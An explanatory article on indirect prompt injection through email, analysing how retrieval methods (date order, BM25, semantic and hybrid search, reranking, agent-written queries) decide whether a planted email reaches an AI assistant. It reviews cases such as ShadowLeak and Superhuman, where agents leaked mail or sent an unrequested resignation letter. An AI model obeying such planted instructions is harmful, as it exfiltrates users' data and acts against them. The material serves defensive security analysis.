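# How an attacker's email gets into an AI assistant's retrieved context

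## What has to happen before an email can influence an assistant?

An AI email assistant uses a person's mailbox to answer questions and do chores, such as drafting a reply or finding a document. It is built around a large language model, which takes in and produces text. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never talks to the assistant puts instructions into material it will process later, such as an email, and relies on the model to act on them as if they had come from the user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case from Google DeepMind's work on its own models, in which a user asks for a summary of an email and the model instead forwards the user's private messages to the attacker. Commercial products have had the problem too. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot catalogued in 2025, let an attacker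 extract data by sending an email, without any action by the user.

A fetched email can influence an assistant because the software puts it in the same body of text, the context, as the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the earlier conversation, and the model works from all of it. Shi and colleagues say this mixing makes the attack possible because current models do not perfectly separate the instructions they should trust from data they should not. Training has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the files, settings and program output that 19 models encountered while doing computer tasks. The instructions influenced the models' actions in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least.

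An email can influence an assistant only once it is in the model's context. A working mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages, and giving the model all of them for every question would be slow and expensive, if it were possible at all. So the software selects a few, in a step called retrieval, and an attacker's email has no effect unless it is among them.

### A question about parental leave

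Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant how many weeks of parental leave she can take. Her mailbox contains an announcement from the personnel department with the answer, an exchange with her manager about dates, and several thousand unrelated messages. It also contains a planted email from a stranger that mentions parental leave and carries hidden instructions for the assistant.

The model did not learn this company's leave policy in training, so the assistant has to look it up using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) describes three parts of RAG: a retriever, a store of documents and a language model. In this example, the store is the mailbox. The retriever returns the handful of items most relevant to the question, the software joins them to the question, and the model answers from the combined text.

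Before anyone asks a question, the software has to prepare the store. It usually cuts long texts into chunks, pieces of perhaps a few paragraphs that it can index and fetch separately, so the model may see the middle of a long email without its beginning or end. A second, smaller model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning. Some of the embedding models tested in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) produce 768 numbers per text, and one produces 4,096. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words.

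When the employee's question arrives, the software makes an embedding of that as well and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the lists' vector lengths. The result runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. In a made-up example with only two numbers per list, the question is (0.8, 0.6), the personnel announcement is (0.6, 0.8), the planted email is (1, 0) and a canteen menu is (−0.6, 0.8). All four have a vector length of 1, so the division changes nothing. The announcement scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, the planted email 0.80 and the menu 0.

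Retrieval passes on only the k highest-ranked items, a rule known as top-k. The planted email in the toy mailbox ranks second, so it gets in only if k is at least 2. Chang and colleagues used a k of 5. Whether an email gets in depends on how the other items score as well as on its own score. A score of 0.80 may be enough in the mailbox of someone who has received two messages about parental leave, but too low in that of a personnel manager who has received hundreds.

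### The chain of stages

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that plant content for an AI assistant to read, describes them as passive because the attacker can't control whether or when the assistant reads that content. An attacker's email can influence the assistant only if four conditions hold.

First, the email must arrive and enter the assistant's index. Arrival does not guarantee indexing. According to Microsoft's documentation, its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, indexes a user's own mailbox but not shared, delegated or archived mailboxes. Microsoft describes indexing of the user's mailbox as "near real-time", so a planted email may be searchable soon after delivery.

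Next, retrieval must select the email. Some systems do this in two steps, with an initial search followed by a reranker, a slower and more thorough model that reorders the results and passes on the top few. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) track these steps separately in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, a study of attacks on shopping assistants. They record whether the attacker's text survives the first search, whether the reranker keeps it among the items passed to the model, and whether the model's answer then does what the attacker wanted. Under their definitions, an attack that fails at either of the first two points also fails at the last.

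The email must also get past any filters the developer has installed. Some check incoming text for injected instructions, and others check whether the model has drifted from the user's task. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant protected by such defences. A submission succeeded only if the email reached the model, the defence failed to detect it, and the model called the email-sending tool with the right recipient and content. Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase met all three conditions.

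Last, the model must carry out the instruction. In *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a page with injected instructions ranked among the top five search results and went to the model in 104 test cases. The researchers tried two small models, each with an ordinary prompt and with one that labelled the retrieved pages as untrusted. They could not confirm that either model performed the injected task in any case, though four of the 104 remained undecided in each run. Zhou and colleagues count exposure and hijacking separately because a study that counted only retrieval would have recorded all 104 cases as successes for the attacker.

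### Two factors

For most purposes the chain reduces to two numbers. The retrieval rate is the share of user requests for which the planted email enters the context. Success once read is the share of those cases in which the model carries out the injected instruction, where "read" means only that the text is in the context. Their product is end-to-end success, the share of all requests that end with the attacker's instruction carried out:

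end-to-end success = retrieval rate × success once read

The probability that the email enters the context and the model carries out its instruction is P(R and S) = P(R) × P(S | R), where R is the first event and S is the second. Filters don't need a separate factor, because a filter that removes the email before the model sees it lowers the retrieval rate, P(R), and one that blocks the model's action afterwards lowers P(S | R).

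In a hypothetical example, employees ask their assistants 1,000 questions about parental leave, and each mailbox contains the planted email. The email enters the context in 200 cases, a retrieval rate of 20%. The model follows the email's instructions in 60 of those 200 cases, so the rate of success once read is 30%. End-to-end success is therefore 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%, which matches the direct count of 60 in 1,000.

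The product is exact only if the second factor is measured on the cases in which retrieval delivered the email, as the 30% was. If a laboratory had instead pasted the bare instruction into the context for all 1,000 questions, and the model had carried it out 500 times, multiplying 20% by 50% would give 10%, while the true figure would still be 6%.

The model reads the text that helps an email match a question alongside the attacker's instruction, and that text can change what the model does. Chang and colleagues tested a simulated assistant with access to real emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They added a short prefix to the attacker's email, chosen only to improve its match with the expected question, and compared the results with a condition in which the same instruction, without the prefix, was certain to be in the context. With GPT-4o-mini, the prefixed email reached the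 context every time in the two tasks that follow, so any difference arose after retrieval. The model ran the attacker's program in 26% of trials with the prefix and 4% without it. But it followed an instruction to copy the malicious text into outgoing mail in 46% of trials with the prefix and 83% without it. These figures come from ten questions repeated five times each, which is too few for precise estimates, but the gaps are wide enough to show that the instruction alone doesn't determine how often a model follows it once read.

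The requests themselves are another reason. Write r for the chance that a particular request brings the planted email into the context, and s for the chance that the model then carries out the instruction. End-to-end success is the average of r × s over all requests, and

average of (r × s) = (average r) × (average s) + covariance of r and s

The last term vanishes only if r and s are uncorrelated, and they may well be correlated. An email about parental leave looks relevant when the question is about leave and out of place when the question is about travel expenses, so a model could plausibly treat it differently in the two cases.

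### Tests in which the message is always read

Much of the published evidence concerns only the second factor. In an always-read test, researchers ensure that the injected message enters the context and record how often the model follows its instruction. Yin and colleagues call this setup a "frozen context".

Researchers have put the attacker's text in front of models in several ways. According to Nguyen and colleagues, one early benchmark, BIPIA, joined malicious text to the prompt, and another, InjecAgent, put it into the simulated output of a single tool. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a working assistant. It has 629 security test cases, and its simulated services include an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The software checks which tools a task requires and places the injections in their output, so a model that does the task properly will come across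 them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Each attack went into a marked gap in a conversation that the organisers had written in advance. In one scenario, the user has asked about urgent emails, and the attacker's message is already among the results.

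Researchers have a good scientific reason to leave out the search. When a planted email fails in a complete system, the cause could be the search, a filter or the model, and the overall failure rate does not show which. Fixing the context rules out the search as a cause. It also lets researchers compare two models on identical input, even if one product's search would have found the email and the other's would not. Guo fixes the retrieved sources to study how they compete once they are all in the model's context, and checks separately that a search would find the malicious ones.

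The other reason for testing with an email that is always read is caution. For a given email and set of requests, the end-to-end success rate cannot exceed the success rate once the email is read, because the retrieval rate cannot exceed 100%. A developer can therefore use the always-read figure as a ceiling without knowing anything about customers' mailboxes. Dziemian and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in the world. Their attackers also had other advantages, since they could see the prepared conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Shi and colleagues also tested the model alone, without the additional safeguards that surround it in Google's products.

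The always-read test sets a ceiling only for the wording that the researchers tested. In the code-running example from Chang and colleagues, the always-read result was 4%, but a reworded email that had to be retrieved through search reached 26%. Even where the ceiling holds, the real rate may be far below it, and the test doesn't show how far. Chang and colleagues object to such tests because they show what happens after an email is retrieved, but not whether it would have been retrieved.

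How much that omission matters depends on what the user asks. If the employee asks her assistant to summarise this morning's messages and the planted email is among them, it enters the context whatever its wording, so the success rate measured when the assistant always reads the email is close to the real rate. If she asks about parental leave, the email has to outrank the genuine messages on the subject, and the measured rate may be much too high. It remains to establish how much retrieval lowers the success of real attacks, and for which requests.

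## How do assistants choose which emails to read?

An assistant can rank the emails in a mailbox by date, wording, meaning or a mix of these. The same planted email may rank high under one method and low under another. For example, suppose a mailbox holds six messages and the employee asks "How many weeks of parental leave can I take?" The search engine drops the common words, which leaves "weeks", "parental" and "leave". The table gives each email's age and length, and how often it contains each of those words.

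| Email | Age | Length in words | "weeks" | "parental" | "leave" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen menu | 1 hour | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager's reply | 1 day | 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Client's project schedule | 2 days | 120 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Security reminder | 4 days | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Planted email | 7 days | 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Personnel announcement | 30 days | 300 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The manager's reply is about the employee's plans but uses the phrase "time at home with the baby". The security reminder tells staff to lock their screens when they leave their desks. All the numbers are invented.

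### Newest first

Sorting by date requires no analysis of the text. In this mailbox, the planted email is the fifth newest and the announcement, which holds the answer, is the oldest. An assistant that retrieved only the three newest messages would miss both.

An outside sender can choose when to send emails and how many to send, but can't control when the employee asks her question or how much other mail arrives before then. Both affect whether a message is still among the newest when she asks. Some tasks involve no ranking. For example, eligible ChatGPT users can set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, with optional conditions on the sender or subject.

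Email searches often filter by keyword and then sort the matches by date. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reads Microsoft 365 data, is one example. Microsoft states that it returns at most 25 email results per page, sorted by date unless the developer chooses to put the three most relevant messages first and sort the rest by date. In the toy mailbox, a filter that requires the word "parental" leaves only the announcement and the planted email, and date order then puts the planted email first. Genuine policy announcements are often old, so sorting the matches by date can favour a recent imitation.

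### Keyword search and BM25

Many search engines rank keyword matches with BM25, a formula that information-retrieval researchers developed in the 1990s. It gives an email D a score for a query Q by adding up a contribution from each query word t:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

IDF(t) = ln[1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5)]

Inverse document frequency (IDF) makes rare words count for more. N is the number of emails in the mailbox, and n(t) is the number that contain the word t. In this mailbox of six emails, "parental" occurs in two and has an IDF of 1.03, "leave" occurs in three and has 0.69, and "weeks" occurs in four and has 0.44.

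The rest of the formula measures how prominent the word is in the email. The number of times the word occurs is f(t, D), and the constant k₁, often 1.2, limits how much repetition can add. In an email of average length, with k₁ at 1.2, this part of the formula equals 1 for one occurrence, 1.57 for three and 2.12 for thirty, and it always stays below 2.2.

The formula also corrects for length, because a long email will contain more of almost any word. |D| is the email's length and avgdl is the average length in the mailbox, here 120 words. The constant b sets the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and is commonly 0.75.

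With these values the planted email scores 0.64 for "weeks", 1.68 for "parental" and 1.13 for "leave", a total of 3.44. The announcement scores 0.43, 1.38 and 1.07, a total of 2.88. It uses "parental" and "leave" more often than the planted email, but it is three times as long and drops to second place. The security reminder comes third with 0.87, although it has nothing to do with the question.

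The sender writes the subject and body, and so controls the word counts and the length. The subject can matter more than its few words suggest. Microsoft's *Top Search Results in Outlook* lists among its ranking signals whether the search terms appear in the subject or the body, and whether they appear in the order the user typed them. In a mailbox of thousands of emails, the sender has almost no influence on N, n(t) or avgdl. Sending many emails about parental leave would make the word "parental" slightly less rare, which would lower the scores of the sender's own emails along with everyone else's.

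The sender's main difficulty is not knowing the query. If the employee asks "How long can I stay home with the baby?", the planted email scores zero unless it contains "stay", "home" or "baby". The announcement may also score zero for the same reason.

### Semantic search

Semantic search avoids this vocabulary mismatch by comparing embeddings. In Microsoft's example, a user wants to find an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. Copilot's semantic index widens the search to related words such as "elated" and "amazed", so the email doesn't have to contain "praised".

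In the toy mailbox, the announcement, the planted email and the menu keep their earlier cosine similarities of 0.96, 0.80 and 0. The manager's reply gets 0.94 because it is about the same subject in different words, while the schedule gets 0.35 and the reminder 0.28. The manager's reply ranked fifth by keywords but now ranks second. This moves the planted email down to third, so it is left out of the context if k is 2.

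The sender again controls the text, but somebody else chooses the embedding model. Each model places texts a little differently, so wording that is close to a question under one may be further away under another. The sender also doesn't choose where the software splits a long email into chunks. Length has a different effect than in BM25, because each chunk of a long email can be a separate candidate. Sending several emails also gives the sender several candidates, and if more than one makes the top k, they displace genuine messages.

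### Mixing the two

Many systems use hybrid search, which merges the results of keyword search, which is good at finding names, invoice numbers and exact phrases, and semantic search, which is good at finding paraphrases. Their scores are on different scales, since BM25 scores for keyword search have no fixed maximum and cosine similarity for semantic search can't exceed 1. One solution is to ignore the scores and use only each email's rank. In reciprocal rank fusion, an email gets 1 / (60 + rank) from each list it appears in, and the software adds these values. The constant 60 is conventional and limits the advantage of ranking first in a single list.

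The planted email ranks first by keywords and third by similarity, so its combined score is 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323. The announcement ranks second by keywords and first by similarity, which gives it 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325, so it ranks just above the planted email.

| Email | Rank by date | Rank by keywords (BM25 score) | Rank by similarity (cosine) | Rank in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel announcement | 6 | 2 (2.88) | 1 (0.96) | 1 |
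| **Planted email** | **5** | **1 (3.44)** | **3 (0.80)** | **2** |
| Manager's reply | 2 | 5 (0.51) | 2 (0.94) | 3 |
| Security reminder | 4 | 3 (0.87) | 5 (0.28) | 4 |
| Client's project schedule | 3 | 4 (0.61) | 4 (0.35) | 5 |
| Canteen menu | 1 | 6 (0) | 6 (0) | 6 |

If the assistant reads two emails, the planted one is in the context under keyword search and the mix but not under date order or semantic search, even though its sender did the same thing in all four cases.

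The merging method also affects which email ranks higher. Suppose the software divides every BM25 score by the highest one, so that the planted email has 1 and the announcement 0.836, and then averages these with the cosine similarities. The planted email gets 0.900 and the announcement 0.898, which reverses their order. A sender can raise an email's rank on either list by changing its text, but the developer chooses the merging method and the weights. Microsoft describes Copilot's index as both lexical and semantic, so it is a hybrid in this broad sense, but gives no formula for combining the two.

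### Reranking

The stored embeddings are computed before the question arrives, so they can't reflect it, but a reranker's scores can. The usual kind of reranker, a cross-encoder, takes the question and one email as a single input and scores how well they fit. It can therefore distinguish an email that answers the question from one that merely shares its topic. Because it has to run once for every candidate after the question arrives, developers use it on perhaps a few dozen results and never on the whole mailbox.

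Suppose the hybrid search passes its top three emails to a reranker. The announcement states how many weeks the employee can take, so a good reranker should keep it first. The manager's reply discusses her dates but not the entitlement, so it might drop. The planted email's rank depends on whether it looks like an answer. Its sender controls its wording, but not the reranker, the competing emails or how many emails go forward.

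Rankings can also use information that is not in the email. Google announced in March 2025, in *Gmail's upgraded search results help you find the emails you want, faster*, that Gmail's "most relevant" results take account of recency, frequent contacts and the emails that users click most. Microsoft describes Copilot Search, a search page for people with a Copilot licence, as using behavioural signals and relationships within the organisation. A stranger can choose when to send an email but can't easily become one of the employee's frequent contacts. Signals like these should therefore count against a planted email from an unknown address and in favour of one from a colleague's hijacked account, though how much they count is unknown. Google introduced its ranking for lists that people read, and does not state in the announcement whether Gemini, its AI assistant, uses the same order.

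### When the model writes the search

In the systems described so far, the user's question goes straight to the search engine. In an assistant that works as an agent, a model reads the request, writes a search query and looks at the results. It may then open a message, try a different query or answer. The planted email therefore has to match the model's query, which may contain words the user never typed.

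Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a Gmail search tool for such agents. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside software. The model has to convert the request into Gmail's search syntax, which has operators for fields such as sender, date, subject, folder and unread status, because the tool doesn't take ordinary questions. A message must match all the terms unless the query allows alternatives. The tool returns up to 20 threads, or email conversations, by default and 50 at most.

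The model might turn the employee's question into a search for the words "parental leave", which would return both the announcement and the planted email. It might instead search for messages from the personnel department that contain "leave", which would exclude the planted email because it came from a stranger, however well its text matched. Both queries are sensible and the model may write either one, so the same question can retrieve the planted email on one occasion and not on the next.

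Rank matters less here than in a top-2 search because the tool returns up to 20 threads. When only two match, it returns both, whatever their order. In a mailbox with hundreds of matches, the order would determine which 20 the model receives first, and Google does not specify the order in the tool's documentation.

By default the results contain only the subject, a snippet of the body and details such as the sender and date. The model needs a second call to get the full text. It can therefore leave the planted email unopened, but the subject and snippet are already in its context. The sender writes the subject and the body text, and so supplies much of the information the model uses to decide which emails to open.

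ChatGPT's Outlook connection, by contrast, returns the full text of messages found in a search, according to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*. It can search by keyword, sender, subject and date, and a planted email that matches can enter the context whole, without a separate decision to open it. OpenAI warns that broad searches may give incomplete results and suggests using narrower dates or a distinctive keyword. An ordinary Gmail connection creates no personal synced index, and according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, the company has replaced app syncing with live access. ChatGPT therefore presumably depends on the mail provider's own search.

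Anthropic documents less of the mechanism. Its *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that users can search Gmail in natural language, that Claude picks the tools it needs, and that a complex request may take several calls. It doesn't say whether Claude uses the Google tool described above. For the Microsoft 365 connector, Anthropic advises users who get partial results to specify date ranges, use exact phrases from the content and split up complex requests. This suggests that wording still matters a good deal, even with a capable model between the user and the search.

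Microsoft says agents can access the same mailbox by fetching messages directly, running a search or asking Copilot a question. The search is hard to classify. Microsoft calls it semantic search in that list, but its *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)* specifies queries in Microsoft's keyword query language, covering subjects, bodies and attachments. The difference between semantic and keyword search could be large for a planted email, as the toy mailbox shows.

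An agent may also search more than once. According to Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places*, Claude's Research mode runs multiple searches that build on one another. If each search had an independent 10% chance of returning the planted email, five searches would give it a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of appearing at least once. The real gain would usually be smaller, because searches for one request concern the same subject and tend to find or miss the same messages. Later searches can also be too narrow to return a stranger's email, for example if they are limited to one colleague's messages.

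### Unread, junk and external mail

Most of these assistants can access unread mail. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* gives "Show my unread emails" as a sample request, and OpenAI has a similar example for Outlook. A planted email can therefore reach the model before its recipient opens it. It is less clear whether this is true of Copilot. Microsoft lists the user's own mailbox as indexed, but it also describes the personal index as still to come and as covering content that the user creates or interacts with. It doesn't specify whether receiving a stranger's email, without opening it, counts as interacting with it.

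Google's tool for agents excludes spam and trash by default, although a query can include all folders. It also searches archived messages, so a planted email remains searchable if the user archives it instead of deleting it. The evidence about Copilot and junk mail is weak. In a 2024 forum thread, mike_lenart_ma's *Does CoPilot 365 read "blocked" emails, spam, etc.?*, another user reported that Copilot could summarise a message in the junk folder. That was one person's test of an older version, and it doesn't show that Copilot would find such a message through a search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages for their mail connections don't cover junk mail.

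Copilot uses external email unless an administrator prevents it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a setting, in public preview since July 2026, that stops Copilot from using messages from outside domains. With the setting on, Copilot could not find a message from Google about payments that was still in the inbox. Microsoft told customers that the exclusion applies only when an administrator enables it. Licensed users have access to their work data in Copilot by default, so Copilot can ordinarily retrieve a stranger's email like any other. OpenAI and Anthropic let some business customers exclude Outlook messages by sensitivity label, a tag that organisations put on confidential material, but this does not check whether the sender is an outsider.

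In April 2026, Google announced that Workspace customers could type questions into Gmail's search bar and get an AI-written answer (*Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search*). The answer can combine information from several emails, according to Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search*. Neither source explains how Gmail chooses those emails.

Microsoft's and Google's descriptions of mail search in Copilot and Gemini do not disclose how many emails reach the model, which embedding model is used, how large the chunks are, how keywords are weighted against meaning, or whether a reranker follows. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a planted email's rank in a real mailbox from the published information. Researchers have to either measure it by placing test emails in a mailbox and asking the assistant questions, or build their own search system and accept that the commercial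 one may behave differently.

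## When is a planted email read whatever it says?

An always-read test is close to realistic when a request names no topic, as when the employee in the earlier example asks for a summary of her latest emails or asks what she missed today. The same can be true of a scheduled morning briefing, or of an agent that sorts or answers every message as it arrives. When the assistant selects messages by date, the planted email only has to be recent enough when the assistant checks.

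### How long an email stays among the newest

Suppose the assistant reads the k newest emails, and new mail arrives at a steady rate of λ messages a day. A planted email starts at the top and moves down one place each time another message arrives. It drops out once k newer messages have come in, so the time it stays readable is

window = k / λ

With 60 emails a day and a k of 10, the window is 10/60 of a day, or four hours.

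The user also has to make a suitable request during that window. Suppose she makes q such requests a day, at random times. The expected number that fall within the window is qk/λ. For random, independent events like these, the probability that none falls within it is e raised to the power of minus that number, which gives

P(at least one request in the window) = 1 − e^(−qk/λ)

With three requests a day, the expected number is 3 × 10/60 = 0.5 and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. This probability barely changes if the mail also arrives at random instead of at even intervals. The assistant then misses the planted email only if the next ten events are all new messages, which has a probability of (60/63)¹⁰, or 61%.

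The result depends heavily on both k and the volume of mail, which matter equally. The Gmail search tool described earlier returns up to 20 threads by default and 50 at most, which would give windows of 8 and 20 hours if every message were its own thread. For someone who receives 300 emails a day, a k of 10 gives a window of 48 minutes and a probability of about 10%.

Other requests specify a period, such as the last hour or today, instead of a number of messages. The table compares these requests. It assumes 60 incoming emails and three requests a day, all at random times, and that the assistant reads every email from the period.

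| What the assistant reads | How long the planted email qualifies | Chance that at least one request catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from the last hour | 1 hour | 12% |
| 10 newest | 4 hours | 39% |
| 20 newest | 8 hours | 63% |
| All of today's emails | Until midnight, 12 hours on average | 68% |
| 50 newest | 20 hours | 92% |

A retrieval rate is the share of requests that retrieve the email, so it differs from these percentages. When the assistant retrieves the ten newest emails, the rate is 100% for four hours and zero afterwards. Over a week with 21 requests, an average of 0.5 requests would retrieve the email, a rate of 2.4%. An attacker who needs to succeed only once will care more about the 39% chance that at least one request retrieves it.

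### Working hours, bursts and timing

Mail and requests tend to come during working hours. If all 60 emails and all three requests fall within a ten-hour day, the window shrinks to 100 minutes, but the requests also come closer together. The expected number of requests in the window is still 0.5, so the chance stays at 39%.

An email that arrives in the evening can remain among the ten newest all night. This helps the attacker only if the employee asks about her mail soon after she returns, which people are likely to do to find out what they missed. Her requests then no longer come at random times, and the chance that the assistant reads the planted email can be far above 39%.

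A sender who can guess when she will ask has a similar advantage. Suppose she asks for her ten newest emails at noon every day, and mail arrives at random, averaging six messages an hour. An email sent at 11 a.m. has a 92% chance of still being among the ten newest at noon, while one sent at 10 a.m. has a 24% chance. A scheduled briefing runs at a regular time, but an outsider would still have to learn or guess that time. If each briefing covers everything since the previous one, the assistant will read the planted email no matter when it arrived.

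Bursts of emails or requests can make the assistant less likely to read the planted email. Ten quick replies in a busy conversation would push it out of the retrieved context within minutes, unless the assistant counts each thread as one item. If the employee makes her three daily requests in one sitting, at a random time of day, the chance that they retrieve a given email falls to 4/24, or 17%.

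### Processing the whole inbox

Some features read emails regardless of how recent they are. Heinzelmann and Port (*Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2025) found an example in Shortwave, an email client with an AI assistant. Its one-click requests "Organize my inbox" and "Find urgent emails" searched the inbox and passed the contents of all the selected emails to the model. A planted email only had to get past Google's spam filter and into the inbox. Its wording may still have mattered for "Find urgent emails", since Heinzelmann and Port say the assistant could search for keywords that indicate urgency. But an attacker can guess such keywords much more easily than the subject of a particular question.

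An agent that handles each message on arrival doesn't even need a user's request to read a planted email. The ChatGPT tasks for new Gmail messages, mentioned earlier, work this way unless the user restricts them. If an email gets past the spam filter and any such restrictions, the agent retrieves it close to 100% of the time.

An assistant can read a planted email without the attack working. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public test of an agent with its own email address. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with 15 lines of instructions that told it to keep a file secret and not to take various actions requested by email. In three days, 1,600 senders sent it about 4,000 emails, and none extracted the secret. Willison (2026) later put the count at 6,000 attempts, still without a leak.

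After a few hundred attacks in the test, the agent began to skip emails that looked like further attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that the volume pointed to a coordinated security exercise. A single planted email among ordinary messages would come with no such warning, so the result probably overstates how well the agent would resist one.

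### Attacks on commercial assistants

The assistant in Superhuman, another email client, retrieved a planted email solely because it was recent. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, the user asks for a summary of recent mail and the assistant fetches the emails from the last hour, including the planted one, which the user has not opened. PromptArmor also got the assistant to leak parts of more than 40 emails in one response, so the assistant could evidently read far more than ten messages for a single request.

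The evidence from ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, is less clear because the planted email matched the user's request by both date and topic. Deep Research reads sources and writes a report, and users can connect it to Gmail. In the security company Radware's technical account, *ShadowLeak*, the user asked it to "do deep research on my emails from today" and to check "every source which could supply information about my new employee process". The agent read a genuine personnel email and the planted one, whose subject line was about a restructuring package. The demonstration therefore can't show which match was needed. Radware's shorter advisory, also called *ShadowLeak* (2025), lists two requests that would expose a user: "summarize today's emails" and "research my inbox about a topic". The planted email's topic is irrelevant only to the first request, which selects emails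 by date alone.

Radware's success rates for ShadowLeak apply only once the agent has read the email, so they don't estimate how often it would find the email in a busy mailbox. According to the advisory, a simple version of the instruction worked about half the time. Radware reports a 100% success rate for the final version in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. The improvement came from rewording the instruction and disguising where the stolen data would go.

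A later attack on ChatGPT may have needed even less from the user. Radware's *ZombieAgent* states that any Gmail-related request made ChatGPT read the inbox and come across the planted email. But Radware doesn't give the wording of the requests, and a search limited to one colleague's messages should leave out a stranger's email.

An agent may read a planted email even when the user's request isn't about reading mail. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on an agent that operates a web browser on the user's behalf. While drafting an out-of-office reply the user had asked for, the agent came across a planted email in the inbox, followed its instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI doesn't explain why the agent read that email. A browser agent works from the pages it sees, so recent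 emails presumably come into view during other tasks.

Calendar invitations give the sender more control over timing than emails do. New mail pushes an old email down the list, but the sender of an invitation chooses the event's date and therefore the week in which it will come up. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates several attacks on Google's Gemini that put the instructions in a meeting's title. When the user asked "what are my next events?" or "read my events for this week", Gemini fetched the title with the rest of the schedule. The user's calendar settings determine whether a stranger's invitation appears on the calendar without being accepted.

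The vendors have all responded, but mostly by limiting what can happen after the assistant has read the email:

- OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak by early August 2025. Radware says that OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, which ShadowLeak had used to send data out. ZombieAgent got around that restriction, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December 2025. For the browser agent, OpenAI released a model trained to resist the newly discovered attacks and strengthened the surrounding safeguards.
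- Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features three days after PromptArmor reported them, and released patches until January 2026.
- Shortwave added warnings before links open, showed users what the assistant was saving to its memory and told the model to be cautious about hidden instructions. It also restricted web browsing to paying customers.
- Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers that look for injected instructions, according to its statement in Nassi and colleagues.

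Google's classifiers might keep some planted emails from reaching the model, but none of the other measures described changes which emails the assistant fetches. So in most of these products, a request for today's mail would probably still bring a planted email into the context, although it should now be less able to do harm.

### Tests of 63 email agents

The broadest evidence comes from the 2026 version of *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, by Wu, Nan and colleagues. They collected 63 working email agents from GitHub and Hugging Face and attacked them through test mailboxes stocked with invented older messages. The planted emails posed as notices of technical faults in the mail system. With Gmail as the mail service, the researchers tried each agent with six different models and repeated the attack until it worked, which it eventually did for all 378 combinations of agent and model.

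Despite that result, a single email often failed. The 378 successes took 696 attempts, a success rate of 54%. The rate ranged from 42% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 71% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

The test conditions made retrieval easy. In examples from the researchers' controlled trials, the user says "Check my latest email" or "Read and summarize the latest email", and the agent's search of the primary inbox returns the planted message. The testing software waited five minutes by default after sending each attack, to give the agent time to process it. In a test mailbox, little or nothing else would have arrived in the meantime.

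If a mailbox receives 60 emails a day and the agent reads only the newest message, k is 1 and the formula gives a window of 24 minutes. If other mail arrives at random, a planted email has an 81% chance of still being the newest after five minutes. But if the user makes three requests a day at random times, the chance that the planted email is the newest during any of them is only about 5%. The 54% figure is therefore a reasonable guide for an agent that runs whenever a message arrives, but much too high for one whose user occasionally asks about her latest email.

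Wu and colleagues describe 90% of the 63 agents as "fully automated", meaning they act without asking the user to confirm each step. This doesn't imply that the agents read every incoming message unprompted. The researchers reported the problem to the developers of all 63 agents and of four frameworks used to build such agents. Of these 67, 22 acknowledged it, but the flaws were still unfixed at publication.

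### How common are these requests?

How much this matters depends on how often people ask for recent mail and how often they ask specific questions. PromptArmor calls summarising recent mail a "quite common" use of email assistants. Nassi and colleagues class requests for recent emails or upcoming meetings as frequent, and requests for recent Google Docs as less frequent. They argue that the average user checks meetings or emails several times a day. These are security researchers' judgements, not counts of requests, and people who check their email several times a day may not use an assistant to do it.

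The chance that a planted email is read could depend heavily on how often the user asks for recent mail. Suppose someone gets 60 emails a day and makes ten requests a day to an assistant, which reads her ten newest emails whenever she asks for recent mail. If one request in ten asks for recent mail, the assistant has a 15% chance of reading a planted email at least once. If half do, the chance is 57%.

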